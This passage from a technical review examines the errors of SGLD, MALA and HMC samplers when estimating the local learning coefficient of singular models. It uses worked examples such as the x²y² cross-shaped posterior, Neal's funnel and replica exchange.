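Lau and colleagues recommend choosing SGLD's step size so that MALA's acceptance probability, computed for some of the steps without rejecting any, averages between 0.9 and 0.95. For d quadratic directions of equal curvature a, a full-batch Langevin step of size ε has a mean energy error of d(εa)³/32. The high-dimensional formula for the acceptance rate gives 0.9 when this error is about 0.032, so εa ≈ d^(−1/3). ULA's relative bias is then about 0.25·d^(−1/3), or 2.5% for a thousand directions and 0.25% for a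 million. If the curvatures differ, the same energy error implies a smaller bias.

In a large model, a step size that passes this test leaves little discretisation error for an acceptance step to remove. The test as calculated here uses full-batch losses and gradients, so it does not limit minibatch noise. For a million directions and noisy data with nβ/m = 145, the same step size would make SGLD's estimate about 37% too high.

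Minibatches can also add error to the average loss, because Lau and colleagues average L_m instead of L_n. Suppose the data have Gaussian noise of known variance, so a single data point's loss has a standard deviation of 0.71 at the minimum. Their larger runs average 5,000 minibatches of 500. If every minibatch were a fresh random draw, the standard error of λ̂ from this source alone would be about 72,000 × 0.71/√2,500,000 ≈ 32, however small λ is. Lau and colleagues shuffle the data once and go through it in order, so most of this error cancels over each full pass, and their noiseless data make it smaller still. A corrected sampler avoids the problem without extra computation, because its acceptance step already computes L_n(w) at every point.

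These biases raise the estimate, while a chain that is too short lowers it, because the chain starts at the minimum. The two errors can cancel, so an uncorrected chain may give the right value by accident.

### SGLD with shrinking steps

Letting the step size fall towards zero removes SGLD's bias without an acceptance step, but slows convergence. Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014), in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, quantified the slowdown when the k-th step has size δ_k proportional to k^(−α) and each sample is weighted by its step size in the average. After k steps, the chain has simulated the Langevin diffusion for a total time T = δ₁ + … + δ_k. The average has random error of order T^(−1/2) and bias of order (δ₁² + … + δ_k²)/T.

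For α below 1/2, the random error falls as k^(−(1−α)/2) and the bias as k^(−α). A larger α reduces the bias faster but makes the chain explore more slowly. The best compromise is α = 1/3, where both fall as k^(−1/3). MALA's error falls as k^(−1/2). Gaining one more decimal digit therefore takes 100 times as many steps with MALA and 1,000 times as many with SGLD at α = 1/3. With α = 1/2, which Welling and Teh had suggested, SGLD's error falls as k^(−1/4), so it needs 10,000 times as many steps.

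The slower rate comes from the shrinking steps. Full-batch gradients would improve the constant but leave the exponent at 1/3. By this account, the acceptance step is useful mainly because it allows a fixed step size without bias.

Teh and colleagues checked the exponent on a Gaussian model with 100 data points and minibatches of 10. The mean squared error fell fastest at α close to 1/3, at a rate near k^(−2/3), as predicted. They also compared SGLD, using minibatches of 30, with MALA on a three-parameter logistic regression with 1,000 data points. SGLD had the lower error during the first few passes through the data. This comparison somewhat favours SGLD, because they chose its step sizes from a grid to minimise the error after 20 passes, whereas they tuned MALA only to an acceptance rate of about 0.564. Even so, it shows that a better asymptotic rate doesn't guarantee a lower error when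 computation is limited.

The theorem also assumes that the gradient of U grows at most linearly, which is false for the squared loss of a two-layer linear network.

### SGLD with a fixed step

In practice, step sizes rarely shrink to zero. *(Non-) asymptotic properties of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015) describes a common practice of decreasing them only up to a point.

Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, analysed fixed steps for strongly log-concave posteriors, where U curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. They used the usual step size, proportional to 1/n. As n grows, the variances of the true posterior and of ULA's samples both shrink as 1/n, but the variance of SGLD's samples stays above a positive constant.

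In a quadratic direction with curvature a, SGLD's variance is (1 + εs²/4)/(a(1 − εa/4)), where ε is the step size and s² is the variance of the minibatch gradient noise. At β = 1, a grows in proportion to n, so a step size proportional to 1/n keeps εa fixed. Since s² grows as n², εs² grows as n. The numerator and denominator then both grow as n, and the variance approaches a constant. The injected noise becomes negligible next to the minibatch noise, and SGLD behaves like ordinary stochastic gradient descent. In the tempered posterior used for the LLC, nβ replaces n, and SGLD's relative error grows as nβ/m if εa and m stay fixed.

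Brosse and colleagues confirmed this on a logistic regression with two parameters and n data points, with n between 100 and 100,000. They measured how far the average of the samples lay from the posterior's peak. The distance fell as 1/n for ULA and levelled off for SGLD and stochastic gradient descent.

Smaller steps or larger minibatches can reduce the bias, but both use up the computational saving. If the step size stays proportional to 1/n, the analysis requires minibatches proportional to n. Reducing the gradient noise itself takes less computation. Brosse and colleagues' SGLDFP method subtracts from each minibatch gradient the gradient of the same minibatch at a fixed reference point, the minimum of U. The noise cancels exactly at the reference point and is small nearby. In their theory, SGLDFP is about as accurate as ULA, and its computation per step doesn't grow with n, apart from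 the initial computation needed to find the minimum.

LLC estimation already has a natural reference point in w*, so SGLDFP's subtraction would require one extra minibatch gradient per step. With noiseless data it would change nothing, since the subtracted gradients are already zero. SGLDFP still has ULA's discretisation error, and the proofs don't cover singular models, where U is flat or nearly flat in some directions.

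### Finite data

Even if a sampler draws exactly from the tempered posterior, the estimate can be far from λ. This is because λ is defined in the limit as the loss tolerance goes to zero, while the samples have losses about λ/(nβ) above the minimum.

The loss x²y² on the unit square 0 ≤ x, y ≤ 1 shows how slow the approach to the limit can be. Like the loss a²b² of the model abx, it has λ = ½ and multiplicity 2. Use a flat prior, ignore the randomness of the data, and write N = nβ. The posterior's normalising constant is

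Z(N) = ∫∫ exp(−Nx²y²) dx dy.

The product u = xy of two uniform variables has density −log u, so the double integral reduces to a single one:

Z(N) = ∫₀¹ exp(−Nu²)(−log u) du.

Substituting t = √N u and extending the upper limit to infinity, which changes the result by a negligible amount, gives

Z(N) ≈ N^(−1/2) ∫₀^∞ exp(−t²)(½ log N − log t) dt = (√π/4) N^(−1/2) (log N + 1.96).

The constant 1.96 is Euler's constant plus 2 log 2. The expected loss is −d log Z/dN, and multiplying by N gives

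nβE[loss] ≈ ½ − 1/(log(nβ) + 1.96).

With 100,000 data points, nβ is about 8,700 and the estimate is 0.41 instead of 0.5. It rises to 0.42 with a million data points and 0.45 with a billion. For the estimate to come within 1% of the correct value, nβ would have to be about 10^86. In general, a multiplicity above 1 lowers the estimate by roughly (multiplicity − 1)/log(nβ).

A sampler that explores this cross-shaped posterior badly would add its own error to this one. A chain that returned 0.5 at n = 100,000 would match the theoretical λ but would be sampling the wrong distribution, so a fair test of a sampler on this loss should use 0.41 as the target.

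Finite-data error also has sources other than multiplicity. The loss cw² + w⁴ with c > 0 is quadratic near zero, so λ = ½. With c = 0.001 and n = 100,000, however, most samples lie where the quartic term dominates, and even a perfect sampler gives an estimate of 0.265, close to the value of ¼ for a pure quartic loss. The estimate differs from λ because it describes the geometry at the scale of loss that the samples reach, which may be more useful than the limit for some purposes.

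### The randomness of the dataset

The calculations above used the population loss. With a real dataset, the random term in Watanabe's expansion adds an error to λ̂ of

U_n √(λ/(2 log n)),

where U_n has mean zero and, for large n, is approximately Gaussian with a variance that depends on the model. Every sampler that runs on the same dataset inherits the same U_n, so a longer chain, or several chains, can't average it away. Halving this error by collecting more data means raising n to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to 10^12. Relative to λ, the error is U_n/√(2λ log n). If U_n is of order one, a network with λ = 1,000 and a million data points has an error of about 0.6%, so the problem is worst in small models.

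*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Imai, 2019) notes that fluctuations of this size occur only in singular models. In a regular model, the noise in the data raises the loss on one side of the minimum and lowers it by the same amount on the other. These effects cancel to this order, leaving a smaller error of order 1/log n.

Imai proposed a different estimator, which uses the variance of the total loss instead of its mean:

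λ̂_V = β² Var[nL_n(w)].

The variance-based estimator works because the gamma distribution behind Watanabe's estimator has variance λ as well as mean λ. It doesn't require the value of the loss at the minimum, and its leading fluctuation across datasets is half as large as that of Watanabe's estimator. Multiplicity still biases it. For x²y² at n = 100,000, the same formula for Z gives 0.40.

Imai tested λ̂_V on a mixture of two Gaussians fitted to data from a single Gaussian, for which λ = 0.75. He ran HMC on 1,000 simulated datasets of each size. The average estimate fell from 0.835 with 50 data points to 0.764 with 1,000, but the standard deviation between datasets stayed close to 0.14. In theory, it should have fallen by about a quarter. The standard deviation also includes the Monte Carlo error of each HMC run, which Imai doesn't report separately. With 1,000 data points, it was ten times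 the remaining bias.

Averaging over k independent datasets divides the variance of the fluctuation by k. This is easy when a researcher can simulate the data. For a trained network with one fixed training set, splitting the data would increase the finite-data bias because each part would be smaller than the full set.

### How sampler errors enter different estimators

The choice of estimator also affects how much damage a faulty chain does. Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, proposed

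λ̂_T = ( E[nL_n(w)] − nT_n ) / log n,

where the expectation is at β = 1/log n. The quantity T_n is the average loss of the Bayesian prediction on the training data. To compute it, one averages the probability p(X_i|w) over the ordinary posterior, at β = 1, and then takes the negative logarithm. T_n replaces the loss at the minimum, so the method needs no w*, but it does need samples at both temperatures.

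Takio and Suzuki compared the estimators on a mixture of two Poisson distributions fitted to 750 data points from a single Poisson distribution, where λ is again 0.75. The variance of λ̂_T over 300 estimates was 0.0043, compared with 0.0172 for Imai's estimator. The variance of Watanabe's two-temperature method ranged from 0.053 to 0.007, depending on the gap between the temperatures. The numerators of λ̂_T and the two-temperature estimates varied by similar amounts, but the two-temperature method divides by the difference between the two values of 1/β, which is small when the temperatures are close, while λ̂_T always divides by log n.

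Takio and Suzuki also examined how a faulty chain affects the estimates. They fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to 1,500 data points from a single Gaussian, where λ = 1.25, using 4,000 samples per estimate. In one run, Imai's estimator returned 4.07 and λ̂_T returned 1.59, while both returned values between 1.19 and 1.32 in the runs just before and after. Takio and Suzuki attributed the jump to abnormal values in that run's likelihood trace. To isolate the effect, they added 50 artificial outliers to a normal run and gradually lowered the outliers' likelihood. The error of λ̂_T grew linearly, and that of Imai's estimator grew quadratically.

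Outliers affect the two estimators differently because λ̂_T uses the mean of the total loss nL_n, while Imai's estimator uses its variance. Suppose a fraction f of the samples have a total loss that is higher than the rest by D. The mean rises by fD, which shifts λ̂_T by fD/log n. The variance rises by about f(1 − f)D², which Imai's estimator multiplies by β². With 50 outliers among 4,050 samples and D = 100, λ̂_T shifts by 0.17 and Imai's estimator by 2.3.

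The standard LLC estimator uses the mean loss, so outliers affect it linearly. Discretisation bias affects the variance more than the mean. In a quadratic direction, ULA multiplies typical losses by 1/(1 − εa/4), so at εa = 0.4 the mean is 11% too high and the variance 23% too high. An estimator based on the variance therefore needs a more accurate sampler. An acceptance step guards against outliers from unstable steps, but it does not stop a short chain from visiting a high-loss region of the posterior too often.

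### When w* is not a minimum

The LLC estimator subtracts L_n(w*), which assumes that w* is a minimum of L_n, but even the exact minimum of the population loss usually is not. In a regular model with d parameters that fits the true distribution, the lowest value of nL_n is on average d/2 below its value at the population minimum. With a perfect sampler and a weak localising prior, the estimator therefore returns (d/2)(1 − β) on average, which is about 7% too low for a million data points. Subtracting the minimum of L_n instead removes this error in the regular case.

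The estimate's error can be much larger if the network's training stopped early. If a nearby minimum has a loss lower by Δ, and the localising prior lets the chain reach it, a perfect sampler returns λ − nβΔ, where λ is that minimum's coefficient. With a million data points, the estimate becomes negative once Δ exceeds 0.014 for λ = 1,000, or 0.00014 for λ = 10.

A better sampler can make this problem more visible. Suppose that w* is at the minimum along 100 sharply curved directions and four posterior standard deviations away from it along 10 nearly flat ones. Each sharp direction contributes ½ to the estimate, for a total of 50. Each flat direction contributes ½ − 4²/2 = −7.5, for a total of −75. A chain long enough to explore the sharp directions but not the flat ones hasn't converged, yet it gives a plausible estimate of about 50. HMC, whose long trajectories can cross the flat directions,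 would give −25, which is the correct expectation for this w*.

Even when w* is a local minimum, the chain can move to a region of lower loss. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger localising prior, but warn that the first two risk exploring too little. Shortening the chain, or reducing the step size without lengthening the chain, can turn a negative estimate positive because the chain never reaches the lower-loss region. A stronger localising prior changes the target distribution, so it would affect a corrected sampler in the same way as SGLD.

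In their experiments on ResNet18, an image classifier, Lau and colleagues used the same sampler settings for many training checkpoints and removed negative estimates and diverged chains by hand. They report that these were rare and that removing them widened the error bars without changing the curves. An acceptance step would have prevented chains from diverging through numerical instability, but it would not have removed any negative estimates caused by points near w* with lower loss than w* itself.

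## Why is a singular posterior hard to sample?

An acceptance step makes the posterior the chain's stationary distribution, but the chain still has to move through all of it, and the shape of a singular posterior makes this difficult. For example, the loss x²y² with a flat prior on the square |x|, |y| ≤ 1 gives a tempered posterior proportional to exp(−tx²y²), where t = nβ. With n = 100,000 data points and β = 1/log n, t is about 8,686.

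### Two crossing valleys

The loss is zero along both axes, so the posterior density is highest along two straight valleys that cross at the origin. At a fixed x, the density in y is Gaussian with standard deviation

1/√(2tx²) = 0.0076/|x|.

The valley along the x-axis is therefore 0.0076 wide at x = 1 and ten times wider at x = 0.1. Near the origin the two valleys merge into a central region about t^(−1/4) ≈ 0.1 across. The posterior has a wide centre and four long arms that narrow towards their ends.

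The arms hold most of the probability. Integrating over y gives a density in x proportional to 1/|x|, except very close to zero, so x is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 0.1 and 0.2. The central square |x|, |y| < 0.1 contains about 17% of the probability, and the outer halves of the arms contain about a quarter.

In an arm, leapfrog is stable only for step sizes below two standard deviations, or 0.015/|x|. This limit is 0.15 at x = 0.1 but only 0.015 at the end of the arm. Numerical analysts call this problem stiff because the chain must travel mostly in one direction with steps short enough for the other. At h = 0.015 and unit speed, a trajectory needs 66 steps to go from the end of an arm to the centre, where the same step is several times smaller than necessary.

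### Comparison with Neal's funnel

A similar shape occurs in hierarchical models, in which one parameter sets the spread of many others. The standard test case is Neal's funnel. A variable ω is Gaussian with standard deviation 3, and given ω, each of several other variables is Gaussian with standard deviation e^(ω/2). The funnel is wide where ω is large and very narrow where ω is negative.

*Incorporating Local Step-Size Adaptivity into the No-U-Turn Sampler using Gibbs Self Tuning* (2024) tests NUTS with a fixed step size on this target. Along the funnel's axis, leapfrog is stable only if the step size h is at most 2e^(ω/2), so h = 1/4 is unstable below ω = −4.2. In 250,000 draws, NUTS produced essentially none with ω below −4. That region holds 9% of the distribution and should have received nearly 23,000 draws.

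The cross-shaped posterior is milder than Neal's funnel in one respect. Its width is proportional to 1/|x| and stops shrinking at the edge of the prior, whereas the funnel's width changes exponentially, by a factor of about 400 between ω = −6 and ω = 6.

In other respects, the cross is harder to sample than Neal's funnel. In the funnel, one variable sets the scale of the others. In x²y², x sets the scale of y in one pair of arms, and y sets the scale of x in the other pair. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models* (Betancourt and Girolami, 2013) describes the funnel as a product of sparse data. Informative data can remove the funnel, whereas the arms of a singular posterior get narrower as data accumulate.

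### Divergent transitions

Leapfrog's energy error grows exponentially when the step size h exceeds the stability limit. Suppose h = 0.03, twice the limit at the end of an arm. Leapfrog is then unstable beyond |x| = 0.51. At x = 0.76, each step multiplies the displacement in y by about 7 and the energy by about 47. If a trajectory reaches this point with a typical energy of 1 in the y-direction, its energy exceeds 1,000 within two or three steps.

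Software uses this growth to detect the problem. Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, marks a transition as divergent when the energy error exceeds 1,000 (*Origin of cutoff point 1000 for a divergence*, Stan user forum). A point with that energy error has an acceptance probability of e^(−1000), which is effectively zero.

The locations of divergent transitions are more informative than their number. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) explains that the neighbourhoods that destabilise leapfrog are also the ones most samplers fail to explore, because the curvature there is too high for the step size. On Neal's funnel, the points flagged as divergent collect at low values of ω. On the cross with h = 0.03, they would collect in the outer halves of the arms. These locations are approximate, since Stan saves the trajectory's starting point and one point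 drawn from the trajectory, and the integration may have failed elsewhere.

A run can be badly biased and still have few flags, for two reasons. First, a proposal can fail with an energy error well below 1,000. At x = 0.6 with h = 0.03, the energy grows about elevenfold per step, so a trajectory that takes its last two steps there ends with an error of around 100. HMC rejects it, and the program records this as an ordinary rejection. Second, a chain that seldom approaches the narrow region has few chances to fail there. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026), in *Sampling the Funnel*, warn that a chain confined to the wide part of a funnel can look well mixed on the usual plots.

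A large number of flags doesn't prove that the result is wrong, either. In *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026), between 11% and 22% of 2,000 draws were divergent, but the smallest effective sample size was 207 and the separate chains nearly agreed. The study attributed the divergences to the tail of the prior and concluded that they did not bias the result. For LLC estimation, flags are therefore a reason to investigate, and their absence is weak evidence that the chain has covered the posterior.

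### What missing the arms does to the estimate

Suppose that a chain covers the region |x|, |y| < a correctly but never goes further out. Substituting x = au and y = av gives

tx²y² = (ta⁴)u²v²,

where u and v range over the original square. The chain therefore returns the estimate that a perfect sampler would give with t replaced by ta⁴. Since the exact expectation, ½ − 1/(log t + 1.96), increases with t, missing the arms makes λ̂ too low.

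The table applies this to several step sizes at t = 8,686, assuming the chain never passes the point where leapfrog becomes unstable.

| Step size h | Stable up to | Probability further out | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.41 |
| 0.03 | 0.51 | 25% | 0.38 |
| 0.06 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 68% | 0.21 |

Far out in an arm, tx²y² is quadratic in the narrow direction and averages ½, compared with only 0.08 in the central square. A chain that misses the arms gives too much weight to the centre, so its average of tx²y² is too low.

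The sharp cutoff in the table is a simplification. A trajectory can pass the limit for a step or two without being rejected, and detailed balance still gives each arm its correct share of an infinitely long run. Detailed balance also requires moves into and out of the outer arms to be equally frequent. If the chain rarely enters an outer arm, it must therefore stay there a long time when it does, or the arm would get less than its correct share. An occasional run would get stuck in an outer arm and return an estimate that is too high.

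The starting point matters for the same reason. Every point on either axis is a minimum of x²y², so training could stop far out along an arm. A chain that starts there and explores the arm without reaching the centre gives an estimate of about 0.5 instead of 0.41. If its step size is unstable in the arm, the chain may reject nearly every proposal and give an estimate close to zero.

### More data makes the valleys narrower

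The width of an arm is proportional to t^(−1/2), but the arm extends to the edge of the prior whatever the value of t. Going from 100,000 to a million data points raises t from 8,686 to 72,382 and reduces the width at x = 1 from 0.0076 to 0.0026.

In *Manifold lifting*, Au, Graham and Thiery (2020) studied the same problem for a measurement z = F(θ) + ση, where θ contains the parameters, η is standard Gaussian noise and σ is the noise level. If many values of θ fit the measurement exactly, the posterior concentrates within a distance of order σ of a curve or surface as σ falls. The negative log posterior contains the term (z − F(θ))²/(2σ²). For F(x, y) = xy and z = 0, this term equals tx²y² when σ = 1/√(2t), so adding data to the singular model is equivalent to reducing the noise.

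Random-walk Metropolis, MALA and HMC must all shrink their step in proportion to σ, or the acceptance rate falls to zero. For MALA, the step here is the leapfrog step h, which is √ε. MALA moves along the valley in a random walk, so it needs on the order of σ^(−2) steps to cover a fixed distance. Its gradient points almost straight across the valley and doesn't help it move along the floor. HMC can keep going in one direction, so it needs only on the order of σ^(−1) steps. The number of steps therefore grows as t for MALA and as √t for HMC. Going from 100,000 to a million data points would require 8.3 times as many steps with MALA and 2.9 times as many with HMC, and each full-batch step would use ten times as much data.

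Au and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a two-parameter model whose posterior concentrates around a closed curve. They then proposed a version of HMC that avoids it by treating the noise η as an extra unknown and moving on the surface of pairs (θ, η) that reproduce the measurement exactly. The spread of η is about 1 however small σ is, so the distribution on this surface does not become narrow. In the two-parameter example, the acceptance rate at a fixed step size stayed constant as σ fell.

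This constrained HMC would be hard to apply to a neural network. It needs one noise variable and one constraint per observation, and a matrix with one row and one column per observation. With 100,000 scalar observations, that matrix has 10 billion entries. Au and colleagues also assume that the posterior concentrates around a smooth curve or surface as σ goes to zero, but the set xy = 0 is not smooth where its two lines cross.

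### Smaller steps and mass matrices

Any step size below 0.015 is stable everywhere on the cross, so the simplest fix is to use a step that small. The main difficulty is knowing how small the step must be. Replacing the flat prior with a localising prior of strength γ = 1 centred at the origin extends the arms to about |x| = 3 and lowers the limit to 0.005.

The usual warm-up may not find this limit because, as Betancourt and Girolami point out, the acceptance rate it measures reflects only the places the chain has visited. In their 51-dimensional funnel, divergences began to appear at the theoretically optimal acceptance rate of 0.651. They recommend reducing the step size until the estimates stop changing and divergences become rare, or at least running one extra chain with a smaller step. According to Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, Stan aims for an acceptance rate of 0.8 by default to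 reduce divergences.

Smaller steps do not always solve the problem. *Bayesian hierarchical analysis of a multifaceted program against extreme poverty* (2021) describes a model in which divergences persisted at a smaller step size and disappeared only after changes to the model.

Even a perfectly accurate trajectory has trouble entering a narrow arm. Suppose the puck is at x = 0.5 and moving outwards, with a typical energy of 1 in the y-direction and ½ in the x-direction. As the arm narrows, the puck oscillates faster in y, and the energy of this oscillation rises in proportion to |x|. That energy comes from the puck's motion along the arm. By x = 0.75 none is left in the x-direction, and the puck turns back. HMC has to draw a new momentum before the puck can go further.

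Betancourt and Girolami describe a general form of this limit. A Hamiltonian trajectory conserves total energy, so the potential energy can change only as much as the kinetic energy does, which is typically about d/2 in d dimensions. In their 101-dimensional funnel, this restriction made HMC move in a random walk.

A mass matrix doesn't make the cross easier to sample. By symmetry, x and y are uncorrelated and have the same standard deviation, 0.30, so the best global rescaling treats both coordinates alike. Betancourt and Girolami make the same point about the funnel, where strong local correlations cancel when averaged over the whole distribution.

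### Metrics that depend on position

The right rescaling differs across parameter space, so Riemannian HMC replaces the mass matrix M with a matrix G(w), called a metric, that depends on the parameters. It draws the momentum with covariance G(w). A common choice of G is the Fisher information matrix plus a term from the curvature of the prior.

The Fisher matrix alone would fail in a singular model because G must be invertible. For a model whose output is xy, the Fisher matrix is proportional to the column vector (y, x) times its transpose, so it has rank one except at the origin, where it is zero. Adding a localising prior of strength γ makes G invertible. If the Fisher term is scaled to match the tempered posterior, then on the x-axis G has entries γ along the valley and 2tx² + γ across it, which is the desired rescaling there.

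An alternative is the SoftAbs metric, which smoothly maps the eigenvalues of the Hessian of U to positive numbers. Betancourt and Girolami used it on hierarchical models. A well-chosen metric also adds ½ log|G(w)| to the energy. This term can store and release energy along a trajectory and so relax the limit on changes in potential energy.

Both metrics gave less encouraging results near a curved valley, which Au and colleagues tested using their closed curve. Each metric correctly made moves small across the curve and large along it, but the step size still had to shrink in proportion to σ. This is because trajectories with finite steps leave the curve that the exact trajectories would follow. The problem might be less severe for x²y², whose arms are straight. In the model abx with a true slope of 1, however, the minima form the hyperbola ab = 1.

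A varying metric also makes each step harder to compute, because leapfrog's simple updates no longer work and the program must solve nonlinear equations by iteration. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida estimate that each evaluation takes on the order of d³ operations for a dense metric with no special structure. A network with a million parameters would need about 10^18 per evaluation. If the program stops the iteration too early, the moves may not be reversible, in which case the acceptance step doesn't guarantee the right distribution.

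### Step sizes chosen at each point

It takes less computation to keep the ordinary metric and vary only the step size. The program can't simply choose a step that suits the current point, because the return move might start with a different step, which would break detailed balance. Biron-Lattes, Surjanovic and colleagues (2023), in *autoMALA*, solved this problem for MALA. Each iteration has four stages:

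1. Draw a momentum and two random thresholds between 0 and 1, a < b.
2. Start from a default step size and compute the acceptance ratio of the proposal. If the ratio is too low, halve the step until it exceeds a. If it is too high, double the step until the ratio falls below b, then halve the step once.
3. Repeat the search from the proposed point with the momentum reversed and the same thresholds. If it selects a different step size, stay at the current point.
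4. Otherwise, apply the usual MALA acceptance rule.

Biron-Lattes and colleagues proved that autoMALA leaves the target distribution stationary, and compared it with NUTS on a funnel of adjustable difficulty. The first variable, x₁, has mean 0 and variance 9, and the others have variance exp(x₁/s). They made the funnel harder by reducing s from 5 to 0.25. As x₁ goes from −6 to 6, the standard deviation of the other variables grows by a factor of 3.3 when s is 5 and 26 billion when s is 0.25. Each setting had 20 runs, with about a million draws per run for NUTS and half as many for autoMALA.

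autoMALA estimated the mean and variance of the first variable much more accurately than NUTS, with fewer leapfrog steps. The standard estimate of effective sample size could still be very high for NUTS, even though its draws did not represent the target. This estimate measures how strongly successive draws are correlated, and a chain that moves quickly around the wide part gives no indication of what it has missed. Biron-Lattes and colleagues could detect the error because they knew the true mean and variance. An LLC estimate for a neural network has no such check.

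autoMALA's advantage was specific to targets with varying geometry. On funnels with s = 2 and up to 1,024 dimensions it was about as efficient as NUTS, and on ordinary Gaussians NUTS was better.

On the cross, autoMALA should select steps of around 0.1 in the centre and 0.01 at the ends of the arms, which removes the instability. But it still moves along each arm in a slow random walk, because steps short enough for the arm's width are also short compared with its length, and autoMALA draws a new momentum at every step.

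Two more recent methods keep NUTS's long trajectories while adapting the step size. The version tested in *Incorporating Local Step-Size Adaptivity into the No-U-Turn Sampler using Gibbs Self Tuning* starts from a coarse step and halves it until the energy varies little enough over the whole trajectory. On the funnel where ordinary NUTS had stopped near ω = −4, its 250,000 draws showed no such drop. WALNUTS, which Bou-Rabee, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Within-Orbit Adaptive Leapfrog No-U-Turn Sampler*, lets the step size change during a trajectory. At fixed intervals of simulated time, it picks the largest step that keeps the energy error below a threshold. It was substantially more efficient and robust than NUTS on Neal's funnel and on a model of volatility over time.

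WALNUTS seems well suited to the cross because it can take long steps through the centre and short ones in the arms. However, it still needs many full-batch gradients to traverse a narrow arm, and searching for the right step size requires even more.

### Changing the coordinates

Neal's funnel has a simpler solution, which statisticians call a non-centred parameterisation. One writes each dependent variable as e^(ω/2)z and samples ω and z instead. Since ω and z are independent Gaussians, the funnel disappears. In a hierarchical model, this works well for groups with little data. Informative data make z depend on ω again and, as Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida note, the funnel reappears in the new coordinates.

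The same approach fixes only one arm of the cross. Replacing y with v = xy turns the exponent into −tv², so the arm along the x-axis now has the same width everywhere. But it compresses the other arm, where x is close to zero and y is not, into a thin wedge around the point x = v = 0, where the new density becomes infinite.

A different change of coordinates repairs both arms at once. In the quadrant where x and y are positive, let

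s = −log x − log y and f = −log x / s.

The loss is then e^(−2s), which depends only on s. Including the factor from the change of variables, the density is proportional to

s e^(−s) exp(−te^(−2s)),

with f uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of s. At t = 8,686, the distribution of s peaks near 5 and has a standard deviation of a little over 1. With a million data points the peak moves to about 6, and the width barely changes. The posterior no longer has a narrow direction, and more data doesn't create one. Choosing the signs of x and y at random covers the other three quadrants.

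This works because x²y² is a product of powers, which logarithms turn into a sum. Resolving the singularities turns any analytic loss into such a product near a minimum, usually with several overlapping coordinate systems. In principle, this would make any such posterior easy to sample.

The required change of variables is rarely known in practice. Removing redundant parameters is a less ambitious reparameterisation, but Au and colleagues note that suitable coordinates may be impossible to find even in relatively simple models, and that it is hard to know in advance whether a model has such redundancy. If the full resolution were known, it would already give λ, and sampling would be unnecessary.

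### Exchange Monte Carlo

Exchange Monte Carlo, also called replica exchange or parallel tempering, leaves the coordinates alone and uses the fact that the posterior is easier to explore at high temperature. Nagata and Watanabe applied it to singular models. The method runs several copies of the chain in parallel at different inverse temperatures, β₁ < β₂ < … < β_L. Each copy moves with an ordinary sampler, and neighbouring copies occasionally propose to swap their parameters. As *Bayesian Inference for Small-Angle Scattering Data* (2023) sets out, the swap between copies l and l + 1 has acceptance probability

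min{ 1, exp( n(β_(l+1) − β_l)(L_n(w_(l+1)) − L_n(w_l)) ) }.

A swap is always accepted if it gives the colder copy (the one with larger β) the parameters with lower loss. The swap rule is a Metropolis-Hastings step on the joint distribution of all the copies, so each copy keeps its own tempered posterior as its stationary distribution.

On the cross, dividing t by 4 seven times takes it from 8,686 to 0.53. At t = 0.53 the posterior is almost flat over the square, and a chain can move from one arm to another without passing through a narrow region. Swaps then carry those positions down to the colder copies. Local step sizes help a chain move within a narrow region, but they don't give it a shortcut between distant regions as the swaps do.

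How many copies this takes depends on λ. If the volume follows V(ε) = cε^λ, the scaled loss nβL_n at each temperature has a gamma distribution with shape λ, measured from the minimum. The average swap rate is twice the probability that the colder copy has the higher loss, so it depends only on λ and on the ratio r between neighbouring values of β. Equal ratios therefore give equal swap rates at every temperature. For λ = ½ the rate is

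(4/π) arctan(1/√r),

or 59% at r = 4. Eight copies are enough for the cross.

Larger models need temperatures much closer together, because the relative spread of the loss shrinks as 1/√λ. For λ = 1,000, a swap rate of 20% requires a ratio of about 1.06 between adjacent temperatures. At that ratio, lowering nβ from 72,000 to 1 would take about 200 copies if λ stayed the same at every temperature. Each copy must evaluate the full-batch loss and gradient at every step.

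Besides helping the coldest copy move, the extra copies supply the averages at neighbouring temperatures that Watanabe's two-temperature estimator of λ needs. *Fast Bayesian Deconvolution using Simple Reversible Jump Moves* (2020) uses them to obtain the posterior and its free energy, the negative logarithm of the normalising constant, at each temperature. Between swaps, the coldest copy still has to move through the narrow arms, so its step size has the same stability limit as before.

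## Do the convergence guarantees hold, and how long must a chain run?

Most convergence theorems for Langevin and Hamiltonian samplers assume that the gradient of U grows at most linearly with distance. Deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption. But for chains that start at w*, the time needed to move along flat directions matters more.

### Divergence without correction

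ULA overshoots further and further on U(w) = w⁴ once |w| exceeds 1/√ε. Roberts and Tweedie showed in 1996 that it fails to converge for a class of such targets. In 2002, Mattingly, Stuart and Higham proved that for U(w) = w⁴/2 and any fixed step size, |w| has a positive probability of staying above a bound that doubles at every step. The mean of w² therefore goes to infinity as the run gets longer.

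Smaller steps do not make the averages converge, even over a fixed simulated time. Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden (2009), in *Strong and weak divergence in finite time of Euler's method*, divided a fixed time T into N steps and let N grow. For a one-dimensional process whose drift grows like |w| raised to a power greater than 1, the mean of |w| at time T under Euler's method goes to infinity, although the exact process has a finite mean. The divergence comes from very rare runs, whose probability falls roughly exponentially in a power of N while the size of w in them grows as an exponential of an exponential. Almost every individual run still converges to the exact path.

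A finite average from a simulation is weak evidence that the average is right. In one simulation, Hutzenthaler and colleagues used an equation with a cubic drift and noise proportional to the state, so it was not a Langevin sampler. They ran ten batches of 100,000 paths to estimate a second moment whose true value was 1.54. Five batches overflowed, and the other five gave estimates between 0.51 and 0.55. With weaker noise, no batch overflowed, but the estimates were around 0.7 when the true value was 1.24.

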